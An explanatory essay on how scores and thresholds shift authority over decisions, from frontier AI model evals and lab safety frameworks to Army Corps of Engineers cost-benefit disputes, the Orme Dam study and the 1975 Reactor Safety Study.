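# How quantified risk assessment shifts authority over AI deployment

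## Scores, thresholds and the power to decide on release

Before releasing a new model, a lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) tests it for dangerous abilities. Each test, called an eval, is a set of tasks that shows what the model can do or how it behaves. An eval usually produces a score, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly. The lab then compares the score with a threshold, a level at which a rule or promise requires action. If the score is above the threshold, the lab may have to add safeguards, delay the release or cancel it. Governments have begun to set their own thresholds, and outside evaluators, which can be private or governmental bodies, run some of the tests.

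This practice bases part of a decision about danger on a measurement instead of the judgment of executives and officials. Public authorities did something similar in earlier decades with dams, nuclear reactors, workplace chemicals and bank capital. Whether the measurements are accurate is a separate question from who gains and who loses authority over a decision once it rests on a number.

Labs publish frontier safety frameworks, which link test results to safeguards and release decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of such frameworks as "if-then commitments", in which a lab commits to a stated step if a model reaches a stated capability. Labs commonly evaluate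 a model's capabilities, apply safeguards, and then analyse the remaining risk, often with red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Some write up this last stage as a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release.

### Capability and risk

A capability score measures what a model can do under test. It does not measure risk, which is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

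A model's score on a weapons eval could be the same in situations with different levels of risk. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a certain weapon and that 1 in 100 succeeds without AI. If help from a model raises the rate to 2 in 100, the model adds one success a year. The rise from 1% to 2% is the model's uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. If only ten people a year try, the same uplift adds one success in ten years. The model also adds one success in ten years if 100 people a year try but safeguards deny help to 90 of them. These figures leave out severity, which also affects the risk because one success might kill nobody or thousands.

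To get from capability to risk, someone has to estimate how many people will try to attack, how many of them will get access to the model, how much it will help them, how often the safeguards will fail and how bad the outcome will be. Access is one of these quantities, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* objects that existing frameworks and regulations cover what developers must do as capability rises but contain little on who downstream may obtain it. Working with capability is still practical because a lab can measure it before release, when it can only guess the number of future attackers.

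### From a score of 62% to a decision

In another invented case, a lab gives its new model 200 questions about how to rescue failed experiments with dangerous viruses. The model answers 124 correctly, a score of 62%, and the lab's framework sets the threshold at 60%. Setting the threshold is only one of five powers that shape the release decision, and different people may hold them. The others are choosing what to measure, measuring it, deciding what follows from the result, and contesting the result.

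The first decision is what to measure. Somebody chose to test for dangerous virus work rather than fraud or attacks on computer networks, and decided that written questions could stand in for laboratory work. A trial with novices in a real laboratory would resemble the real danger more closely, but it would take months and cost far more. If nobody has built an eval for a hazard, the hazard has no score and no threshold can apply to it.

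The tester makes choices that change a model's score, such as whether the model gets one attempt at each question or ten, whether it can search the web, and how to count refusals. Suppose a model answers 124 of 200 questions correctly, and 20 of its 76 failures are refusals. Its score is 62% if the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, but 69% (124 out of 180) if the tester leaves them out. Chance also affects the score. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all possible questions, the standard error of the 62% score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 69%.

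The 60% threshold lies inside that interval, so whoever sets it must also specify how the rule treats the interval. If the rule applies only when the bottom of the interval exceeds 60%, it does not cover this model, and people who fear the model bear the burden of proof, meaning that the other side wins unless they produce the evidence. If the rule applies unless the top of the interval is below 60%, the burden falls on the lab. The choice of 60% also needs a justification. It might be the average score of practising virologists on the same questions, but no test can determine whether a model that matches them needs extra safeguards. That depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk that a decision-maker declares acceptable.

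The power to decide on release also includes choosing what happens when a score exceeds the threshold, which might be a ban, a filter on biology questions, a release to vetted customers only, or a memo. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which requires the developer's systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries before deployment. The same policy allows a release if its expected benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified, for example where a model with dangerous cyber skills would help defenders more than attackers. Under a clause like this, executives see the score but still decide whether to release the model.

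Finally, anyone who wants to contest the 62% would need the questions, the model's answers and the test settings. The lab has a legitimate reason to withhold them, since public questions can leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. Its system card, the report it publishes with a model, may give little more than the score. A challenger also needs a court, a regulator or some other body with the authority to reopen the decision.

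These powers depend on one another. A body that sets a threshold has little control over release if it has no control over the measurement. If a legislature writes the 60% threshold into law but leaves the questions to the lab, the lab can comply by writing harder questions, without changing the model. An outside evaluator could also run every test and have no say over release.

### Why officials quantify

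The historian of science Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and experts bind themselves to calculation when they are weak and outsiders distrust them. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) uses "objective" to mean the opposite of "subjective" rather than "true". Distrusted experts offer what he calls mechanical objectivity. They follow fixed rules of calculation to exclude personal judgment, so that any two of them should reach the same answer. He suggests defining an elite as the people who may use discretion in matters of public interest, a definition that excludes experts who have to calculate by rule.

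In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the American accounting profession argued that figures alone inform too little and often mislead, and that the public should rely on accountants to interpret them. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and set up their own standards board so that the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, would not dictate everything to them. Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), a review of Porter's book, describes how Victorian accountants and actuaries in England deflected government attempts to standardise insurance firms' accounts, even after serious scandals. They argued that too much openness would alarm the public and that private understandings would work better. The comparison fits Porter's thesis, since the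 profession with more standing kept its discretion.

He tells a similar story about cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a decision's gains and losses in money and compares the totals. Engineers developed it before economists did, particularly at the US Army Corps of Engineers, where political and bureaucratic rivals had cast doubt on decisions based on the Corps's judgment alone.

Porter argues that people who calculate can still hold power. Economists may work close to the centre of government because everybody assumes they are following rules, which he calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". This power is fragile, because evidence that an economist has been arbitrary or creative counts as damning. Numerical rules also shift authority between other parties. Standardised drug trials and mental tests strengthened officials at the Food and Drug Administration and administrators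 in schools, at the expense of the doctors and teachers who dealt directly with patients and pupils.

He does not regret the loss of discretion either. In an interview with the magazine Triple Canopy, he agreed that the authority to deviate from rules is a form of power, but described a welfare office in which a few officials award benefits by their own sense of need. Such officials may respond to the suffering of people close to them, while applicants they see as different fare worst, whereas fixed rules enforce a kind of equality.

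The thesis may overstate how much judgment rules of calculation take away. Somebody still has to choose the inputs, and Porter himself writes that accounting looks routine but conceals many acts of judgment. If those hidden choices matter more than the arithmetic, the experts may have given up less than they appear to have.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is the best-known defender of using numbers in government decisions. His paper *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis for Everyone?* illustrates the method with an air-quality rule that would save twenty lives a year. Studies of what people will pay to reduce their risks put the value of a statistical life at $3 million to $7 million, so the twenty lives are worth $60 million to $140 million. Less illness and better scenery add $40 million, which brings the benefits to $180 million at most.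 If the rule costs $200 million, it fails.

Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis mainly on psychological rather than economic grounds. He argues, as he also did in *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, that people misjudge risks in predictable ways and that quantification corrects for this. People think a danger is likely if an example comes easily to mind, pick up fears from one another, and focus on a hazard while overlooking the drawbacks of removing it. For example, a rule requiring a separate seat for every small child on aircraft might kill children, since some parents would drive instead and driving is more dangerous than flying. Quantification can also favour stricter rules. Cost-benefit analysis helped to justify the removal of lead from American petrol and the Reagan administration's phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals.

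Sunstein also argues that an agency is more accountable when it publishes its accounting, because outsiders can see what it is trading for what. Without that, organised interests get their way with poignant anecdotes. Harvard Law School's *The price is right*, an article on his later book *The Cost-Benefit Revolution*, reports that he celebrates a "technocratic conception of democracy", in which officials attend to the size of effects. He recommends calculation as a way for officials to withstand pressure, while Porter explains the habit as a response to pressure that leaves them little choice. Both could be right, since explaining a habit's origin is compatible with recommending it.

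Critics object to what the total leaves out. Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, argue that life, health and nature have no meaningful price, so an analyst must either invent one or leave them out. Sunstein partly agrees. He accepts that a measure based on what people will pay gives less weight to the poor, who have less money, and suggests using one value for everybody. He also wants losses such as endangered species described alongside the money figure, which he does not think should be decisive. Critics can answer that a figure tends to draw attention away from the description beside it. The computer scientist Ben Recht makes a similar argument in *The Quantification Trap* (2026). He argues that people simplify a situation into numbers so that they can communicate, then treat the numbers as objective, and end up trying to maximise them. He accepts that counting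 gives a society a shared language and clear questions, but regards the choice of what to count as political.

Another objection is that a duty to produce numbers gives an advantage to whoever can pay to attack them. Sunstein himself supplies much of the evidence. Companies that oppose a costly regulation hire talented lawyers, who can find holes in almost any decision based on cost-benefit analysis, even when the agency has done its work well. Sunstein reports that American agencies generally win in court when the statute requires them to consider only whether industry can feasibly comply, and frequently lose when it requires them to balance costs against benefits. He wants judges to defer more to agencies, but a critic may reply that the advantage remains until they do.

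Even a good measure may stop being good once people use it to make decisions. *Measure, manage, manipulate* quotes Marilyn Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure." According to Physics World's *Measuring culture*, the British economist Charles Goodhart devised the law in 1975 for banking policy. The article adds that people's idea of the goal can change along with the measure. For example, schools teach to an intelligence test, and after a while people take intelligence to mean doing well on it.

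*Funny Numbers* (Porter, 2012) describes something similar in nineteenth-century asylums. Officials and donors judged asylums by their cure rates, and in Massachusetts the rate for recent cases rose above 90%. Pliny Earle, who ran another asylum in the state, examined these rates in 1877 and found that Samuel Woodward, the superintendent at Worcester, had divided cures by the number of patients discharged, leaving out those who died there. Very few asylums corrected for relapses, and Earle had not done so either. One of his own former patients had entered the same institution 59 times in 29 years and left it "recovered" 46 times. By the end of the century, the cure rate at some of the largest asylums was below 20%.

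In the late 1860s French doctors tried to fix the statistics by standardizing the categories of disease, the criteria for a cure and the denominator. The attempt failed, partly because war with Prussia broke off the cooperation, and partly because the people who reported the figures did not control admissions. Directors in Massachusetts had already complained that they were held responsible for the cure rate while judges sent them patients who had spent years in a prison or a barn and were about to die.

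## The benefit-cost ratio in American dam building, 1936 to 2002

The US Army Corps of Engineers, an early user of cost-benefit analysis, is a military branch that also builds civilian works such as levees, dams, harbours, and the locks and channels that barges use. The Corps studies and proposes projects, and Congress decides whether to pay for them. The *Flood Control Act* (1936) declared flood control a proper activity of the federal government, but required a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", to exceed its estimated costs. The clause was still in the U.S. Code in August 2026.

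Under that clause it doesn't matter who gains, so a project can pass even if one valley gets all the benefits and another loses its farms. The clause also doesn't specify which effects count, how to price them or who does the calculations. In practice the Corps did the calculations for projects it hoped to build. Analysts usually express the result as a ratio, the benefits divided by the costs, and a project passes if the ratio is above 1. Even a $1 margin was enough, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers in *The Swamp Land Act of 1850*.

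### From the Corps's word to the Green Book

Early in the twentieth century, outsiders usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise its methods. Porter, in *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, says this changed in about 1940, when electricity companies and railways began to contest the figures.

Resources' *Waterway Criteria* sets out the railways' complaint, which was reasonable. The benefit of a waterway is the number of tons it carries multiplied by the saving per ton, and the Corps measured that saving by comparing what railways and barge lines charged, not what the journeys cost them. Suppose a railway charges $5 a ton for a journey that costs it $3, while a barge line charges $2.50, which is also its cost. Each ton that moves to the river saves the shipper $2.50 but saves the country only 50 cents. On 10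 million tons a year, the Corps would count a benefit of $25 million when the country saves $5 million. The Corps knew of such faults, and in 1960 it began to overhaul its procedures.

Conflict between federal agencies did more to change the method. The Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds irrigation dams in the West for the Interior Department, both fought the Corps over water projects. According to Ravetz, the Bureau's calculations suited irrigation and the Corps's suited flood control, and small and large farmers manipulated them in their own interests. The agencies tried to settle the feud by negotiating a common method. When that failed to produce uniformity, they had to defend their makeshift techniques with economic principles that belonged to no single agency.

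In 1950 a subcommittee of the Federal Interagency River Basin Committee set out principles for calculating benefits and costs in *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects*, known to officials as the Green Book. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) lists the Green Book's 1958 edition in a series of federal guidance documents. The others are a Bureau of the Budget circular of 1952, a Senate document that President Kennedy approved in 1962, and the Principles and Standards of 1973. The Army Corps of Engineers had calculated benefits before these documents existed, but its opponents took away its freedom to choose its own methods, as Porter's thesis about distrusted officials would predict.

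### How the discount rate decides

A dam costs money at once and pays it back over decades, so an analyst has to convert future benefits into their present value. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today. If the same benefit arrives every year for n years, the total present value is

B × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

A hypothetical dam costs $100 million and yields $5 million a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the formula multiplies the yearly benefit by 28.4, so the benefits are worth $142 million and the ratio is 1.42. At 7%, the multiplier is only 13.8, the benefits are worth $69 million, and the ratio is 0.69. The final year's $5 million is worth about $1.45 million today at the lower rate and $170,000 at the higher one. The dam passes only at rates below about 4.4%.

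The two calculations differ only in the discount rate. Engineers could spend years improving the estimate of $5 million a year in benefits, and whoever picks the rate would still decide whether the dam goes ahead. This power is greatest for projects whose benefit-cost ratio is close to 1. A dam that costs the same but yields $10 million a year passes at both rates, with ratios of 2.84 and 1.38, and one that yields $3 million fails at both.

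No measurement can settle which discount rate is right. A low rate gives more weight to people who will live behind the dam in 40 years, while a high rate reflects what the $100 million could earn elsewhere. In 1974 Congress adopted a formula for water projects that follows the yield on long-term federal bonds, but the White House budget office has compared the same projects at 7%. The budget office's view matters because, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*, Congress faces demand for more Corps projects than the agency can deliver with recent funding. When bond yields are low, a project can pass the legal test but look too weak at 7% to be included in the budget.

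### Orme Dam and the refusal to name a price

Analysts also had to decide what could have a price at all. A dispute over this arose in Arizona, where the Bureau of Reclamation had planned for more than 40 years to build Orme Dam at the confluence of the Salt and Verde rivers. The reservoir would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 400 people, mostly Yavapai. The sociologist Wendy Espeland spent a year as a social analyst on the Bureau's study of the dam.

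Espeland (1994) found in *Legally Mediated Identity* that the Bureau left the Yavapai out of its reports for the first 30 years of planning. It began to consider them because of the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970. The law requires an agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it does anything that might significantly affect the environment. The agency must also compare a range of alternatives, including doing nothing, and show that it involved the public. The Bureau published its first statement on Orme Dam in 1976. Its consultants reasoned that the Yavapai had survived earlier forced removals and would probably survive this one. The Bureau later withdrew the statement, and in 1978 it started the largest study it had ever conducted.

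The people in charge were planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts, newcomers to an agency that engineers had dominated since 1902. They hoped that a formal comparison of the options would restore public confidence. In *The Struggle for Water*, Espeland contrasts them with the older engineers, who were committed to the dam.

To compare the plans, the newcomers put unlike things on common scales. They expressed economic effects in money, which meant setting a market price on the reservation's land, and converted the public's preferences into a score. For a "Social Well-Being Account", they rated the removal of the Yavapai, the removal of some non-Indian residents and the reduction in floods, then weighted the ratings and combined them into one number for each plan.

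The government offered $33 million for the land, and the Yavapai refused to negotiate. One Yavapai teenager explained, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." Some officials and politicians took the refusal for a bargaining tactic.

Espeland argues that the framework misrepresented the Yavapai's claim whatever figure the analysts chose. Being Yavapai meant having a relationship with that particular land, so pricing it contradicted the value the price was supposed to express. The method also counted only future consequences. In the winter of 1875 the government had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, to an Apache reservation some 200 miles away, and many died on the way. When Theodore Roosevelt created the Fort McDowell reservation in 1903, he promised that nobody would force them off their land again. Breaking that promise would be wrong because of what Roosevelt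 had said, and the analysts had no place for past statements in a table of future effects.

Analysts can give such a loss a very large weight, as a defender of the method could point out. In the social analysis they gave the land a large weight, citing the history of forced removals. Espeland argues that hardly anybody could infer that history from a number. A report with few readers described the history briefly, and the Bureau left it out of the impact statement.

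Yet the same procedure gave the Yavapai formal legal standing, which Espeland considers a big improvement after the Bureau had ignored them for four decades. Most of the community cooperated with the study because a boycott seemed too risky, but they did not rely on it. In September 1981, nearly 100 Yavapai walked 32 miles to the state capitol over three days, in temperatures up to 110°F (43°C). They presented the walk as a re-enactment of the march of 1875, and television coverage brought the history that the analysts had left out to a wide audience.

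Later that year James Watt, the Secretary of the Interior, decided against Orme Dam. He adopted a plan to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one at a different site. The protest had won broad sympathy, and the study had produced an acceptable substitute. Espeland thinks the Bureau would surely have built Orme Dam without this substitute, and would never have devised the substitute if the law had not required it to compare alternatives.

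### The Mississippi locks

In the Corps's own dispute over the Mississippi, both sides accepted money as the measure but disagreed about the inputs. The economist Donald Sweeney had led the economic part of a study of the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers since 1993. The Corps was considering lengthening seven locks, for about $1 billion, to shorten queues of barges carrying grain towards New Orleans. Sweeney's group found that the work would lose up to $20 million a year, according to The Environment Report's *Validity of Corps Study Questioned*. The Corps replaced him in 1998. Sweeney swore in a February 2000 affidavit, which McLeod describes in *Did the Corps Cook the Books?*, that a superior had told him to justify large-scale works or the division would find an economist who would.

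Much of the quarrel concerned a single number, N, which represents how readily shippers leave the river when barges become more expensive. The National Research Council, in *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001), gives the formula:

Q = Q₀ × [(R − y) / (R − W)]^N

Here Q₀ is the traffic the river would carry at the old barge rate W, y is the new barge rate, R is the rate for the next-best form of transport, and Q is the traffic that stays on the river. Suppose that rail costs $15 a ton and that delays push the barge rate from $10 to $12. The fraction in brackets is 3/5. If Q₀ is 10 million tons, 5.4 million stay on the river when N is 1.2, 4.6 million when N is 1.5, and 3.6 million when N is 2. When N is lower, more shippers stay and pay for the delays, so longer locks save them more money.

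The Corps's economists had used 1.5, the middle of a range an expert panel had suggested. In June 1999 Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the district responsible for the study, chose 1.2 for grain. A month earlier he had told a colleague that 1.25 was the value that justified large-scale works. He later called the remark a joke. Army investigators concluded that Mudd knew the new value was mathematically flawed.

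Mudd denied wrongdoing. PEER's *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* (2001) includes his testimony and replies from the group that represented Sweeney. Mudd argued that 1.2 at least came from real data, a survey of grain shipments in Iowa, and that Richard Manguno, the economist who ran the model, had sworn that he could not rule it out. The group replied that one year's figures from one state could not represent five states for 50 years, that Mudd had averaged them incorrectly, and that Manguno had also sworn that Mudd ordered him to use 1.2. Sweeney said that he would not be comfortable with 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0, and would start again with a different formula.

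These claims are compatible. The data were so limited that a wide range of values was defensible, and the officer in charge could pick one that made the project pass.

Sweeney had taken his complaint to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that can require other agencies to investigate such disclosures. In a November 2000 report, the Army's inspector general found against three senior officers, including Mudd, and cleared six other officials, according to News On 6's *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data* (2000). He also found "strong indications" of an agency-wide bias towards favourable evaluations of river construction. The Corps had assigned some of the benefit calculations to shipping and agricultural companies that wanted the locks. All three officers denied wrongdoing, and the Army sent them letters of admonishment.

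The National Research Council then advised the Corps not to use the model results at all. It praised the models' economic theory but faulted their data and assumptions, noting that they had failed to predict even whether grain exports would rise or fall between 1995 and 2000. It also criticised the Corps for neglecting cheaper ways to shorten the queues, such as better scheduling, tradable permits to use a lock, and congestion fees. The choice of alternatives matters as much as N does, because longer locks that look worthwhile when traffic is badly managed can look wasteful once it is managed well. In 2006 John Paul Woodley, the Army official who oversaw the Corps, authorised the project on condition that new models could justify it (MPR News, *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly*, 2006).

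### Deepening the Delaware

An audit, rather than a whistleblower, exposed the flaws in the Corps's figures for the Delaware River. In 1992 Congress authorised the Corps to deepen the shipping channel to Philadelphia and Camden from 40 to 45 feet. In 1998 the Corps put the benefits at $40.1 million a year, mostly from cheaper oil imports, and the costs at $28.8 million, a ratio of 1.39. Members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to check. GAO's auditors reported in *Delaware River Deepening Project* (2002) that they had found credible support for only $13.3 million of benefits a year. With the costs unchanged, the ratio would be 0.46. The auditors cautioned that nobody could know the project's real merits without a new analysis.

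| Type of error | Example | Effect of correction on yearly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculations | The Corps applied a 5.8% growth rate for West African oil through 2005, although the forecast fell to 1.4% after 2000 | −$8.6 million |
| Invalid assumptions | The Corps used 3,600 nautical miles for several container routes, including the one from Australia, which is about 10,000 | −$9.4 million |
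| Outdated information | The Corps used old figures for how fast tankers could unload | −$8.8 million |

The Corps had also discounted the benefits from coal at 8.75% and those from oil at 7.625%, when the rate in force was 7.375%. Correcting the rates and inconsistent dates used in the discounting lowered the yearly benefits by only $0.4 million, because the rates were close together. A computer error that the Corps could not explain had inflated them by $4.7 million. A few mistakes had counted against the project. For example, putting all the benefits into dollars of the same year raised them by $0.9 million.

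GAO also questioned whose benefits should count. Most of the ships that used the river were foreign-owned, but the Corps had in effect credited all the savings to American interests. Under federal guidelines, planners were supposed to count contributions to the American economy. The Corps objected that GAO was assuming foreign gains should not count, and GAO cited the guidelines in reply.

Three levels of the Corps had approved the analysis. The district office checked the accuracy of its own work, the division checked that the paperwork was complete, and headquarters checked that the analysis followed policy. The Corps accepted GAO's call for a new analysis and an outside review. It had already suspended work on the channel in April 2002, and it paused other projects that Congress had authorised but the Corps had not begun to build. In December it announced a new estimate of $1.18 in benefits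 for every $1 spent, and an outside panel judged the economics sound, according to Marine Link's *Delaware River Main Channel Deepening Project Justified* (2002). GAO's *Delaware River Deepening Project* (2010) found that the Corps had corrected the errors but still had several issues to address.

### Restraint or protection

On the Mississippi, the rules restrained the Corps in that its officers could not just tell Congress that longer locks were a good idea. They had to show that benefits exceeded costs, and their search for a suitable value of N left memos and model runs that investigators could follow. Sweeney could allege a breach because law and regulation prescribed the analysis. On the Delaware, GAO could rerun the calculation and make the Corps admit to errors worth millions of dollars a year. Both projects stalled as a result. The barge industry also considers the rules too tight.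 Professional Mariner describes a study, released by the National Waterways Foundation, that criticizes the Corps for counting only savings in transport costs as benefits.

There is also good evidence that the rules protected the Corps. It chose the alternatives, produced the figures and reviewed them itself, and it had an interest in the result. According to McLeod's account of Sweeney's affidavit, one memo set a single division the goal of expanding its projects by $100 million a year. Disputing a ratio of 1.39 is also harder than disagreeing with an engineer's opinion, because it takes economists, the Corps's data and a lot of time. GAO's review of the Delaware project took ten months. The project had kept its authorisation for a decade by the time GAO reported, and less than seven months after GAO discredited its ratio, the Corps had a new one above 1.

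Restraint on the Corps came mostly from people outside its chain of command who had the legal power to examine its calculations. Until they did, the procedure made the Corps's figures harder to attack than its opinions would have been. Outside scrutiny may also have improved the work, since GAO found in 2019 that the Corps's analyses of selected flood projects were generally consistent with best practice. The strongest evidence of restraint would be weak projects that the Corps dropped early because it could not get their ratios above 1. Scandals and audits reveal little about such projects because they concern the ones the Corps was still trying to build.

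## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the probability of a nuclear accident

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, wanted to know how often a reactor core would melt. It had no past cases to count, because this had never happened at a commercial plant of the usual water-cooled type. A core can melt even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive fragments in the uranium fuel keep producing heat. If the cooling pumps fail for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactivity can escape through a breach in the containment building around the reactor.

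Until the mid-1960s, engineers counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity from even the worst accident. In 1966 the reviewers of two large new reactors realised that a molten core might break through it. After that, the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how poorly equipped the industry was to make that argument. One contractor could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. General Electric estimated a less than 1 in 400 trillion chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed, while experts in three countries estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

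According to Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC officially commissioned a new study as a basis for its advice to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents. Wellock, that agency's historian, adds other motives. A 1957 government report, WASH-740, had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people but did not calculate how likely it was. A 1965 update raised the figure to perhaps 45,000, and the AEC did not publish it. A senator and a lawyer for antinuclear groups were now demanding the update, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements. The AEC's general manager hoped that a new study would "bury" the old one. One commissioner, James Ramey, joked that he would oppose the new study if it showed the loss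 of a single life.

As in Porter's account, outsiders no longer accepted the AEC's word. The AEC hired an outsider, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study. In May 1973 he gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences, and they let him go ahead. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time it was finished, in October 1975, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the study as WASH-1400.

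### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's method, now known as probabilistic risk assessment, calculates the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of common failures. Nobody had records of core melts, but there were records of pump, pipe and valve failures.

The analyst first draws an event tree, which starts with a fault such as a broken pipe and runs forward in time. It divides at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence. To find out how likely a safety system is to fail, the analyst draws a fault tree, which runs backwards from the failure to everything that could cause it. If two parts must both fail for the system to fail, their failure probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, the probabilities approximately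 add when they are small.

Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and one power supply. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, so both fail together once in a million. The power supply fails ten times in a million, so the system fails 11 times in a million. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, a break followed by cooling failure melts the core about once in 90 million years. An engineer can also see from the tree that a better power supply would help much more than a third pump.

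This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. But they may share a manufacturing defect, or the same mechanic may have serviced both badly. If 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, the pair fails together about once in 20,000 demands, some 50 times as often as if they failed independently. The whole system then fails about 61 times in a million demands, mostly because of the shared cause. A third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because whatever disables two of them would probably disable all three.

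### Reactors and meteorites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Rasmussen, put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, the chance of a melt at one of them would be about 1 in 200 each year.

The Reactor Safety Study also calculated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. Many people would die only if the containment failed badly while the wind was blowing towards a large population. The team worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population. The worst result was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion. A separate executive summary compared the risks from 100 reactors with those from other hazards.

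| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

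The reactor figures cover only people who would die soon after an accident. The team also estimated how many people would develop cancer. An accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 cancers a year, or about 5,000 in total if that rate lasted for 30 years. The team pointed out that these cancers would be hard to detect among the 17,000 a year that the same population would develop anyway.

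The team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, and wrote that "a broader segment of society" should decide. The NRC was less reserved, announcing in its press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

Opponents of the nuclear industry attacked the study, notably in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with nuclear energy, also wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study.

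### The Lewis review

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty by putting it at a factor of five in either direction.

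Their clearest example concerned shared causes. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of failures affected all three, it would happen once in a million. With little evidence to decide between these figures, the team multiplied them and took the square root:

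√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in 2 million, or 500 times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. The effect on the final result was much smaller. NRC staff later used operating experience to estimate how often the whole shutdown system would fail, and their figure was only four to five times higher than the study's.

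A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown that a shared cause could damage several supposedly independent safety systems at once. It burned through cables that served more than one system, which the builders had broken the rules by not keeping apart. After five and a half hours the operators lost control of the last of eleven relief valves. The only pump still supplying water was too small for the job, but they repaired the valves in time.

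Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix, they calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. They assumed that the last four valves had failed at a random moment, when in fact the valves had failed because they had used up the compressed air they ran on. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to arguing that a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

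Browns Ferry also showed that the study could overstate the risk, because the operators had improvised well and the team's main calculations gave little credit for improvisation. The industry's own Electric Power Research Institute had also reviewed the study, and its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* maintained that the results were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

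One of the reviewers, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, had a deeper doubt about whether anyone could do such an analysis well enough to be confident that the probability of a melt was far below the limit set by experience. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had together run for about 300 reactor-years. Going that long without a melt rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The case for a rate as low as 1 in 20,000 depended on the study's event and fault trees.

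The reviewers were harshest about the executive summary, by far the most widely read part of the study. They said it described the contents poorly and included too little about uncertainty and about consequences other than early deaths. The full study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and even specialists struggled to follow a calculation from start to finish. Anyone who wanted to dispute the comparison with meteorites had to work through the full study first. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

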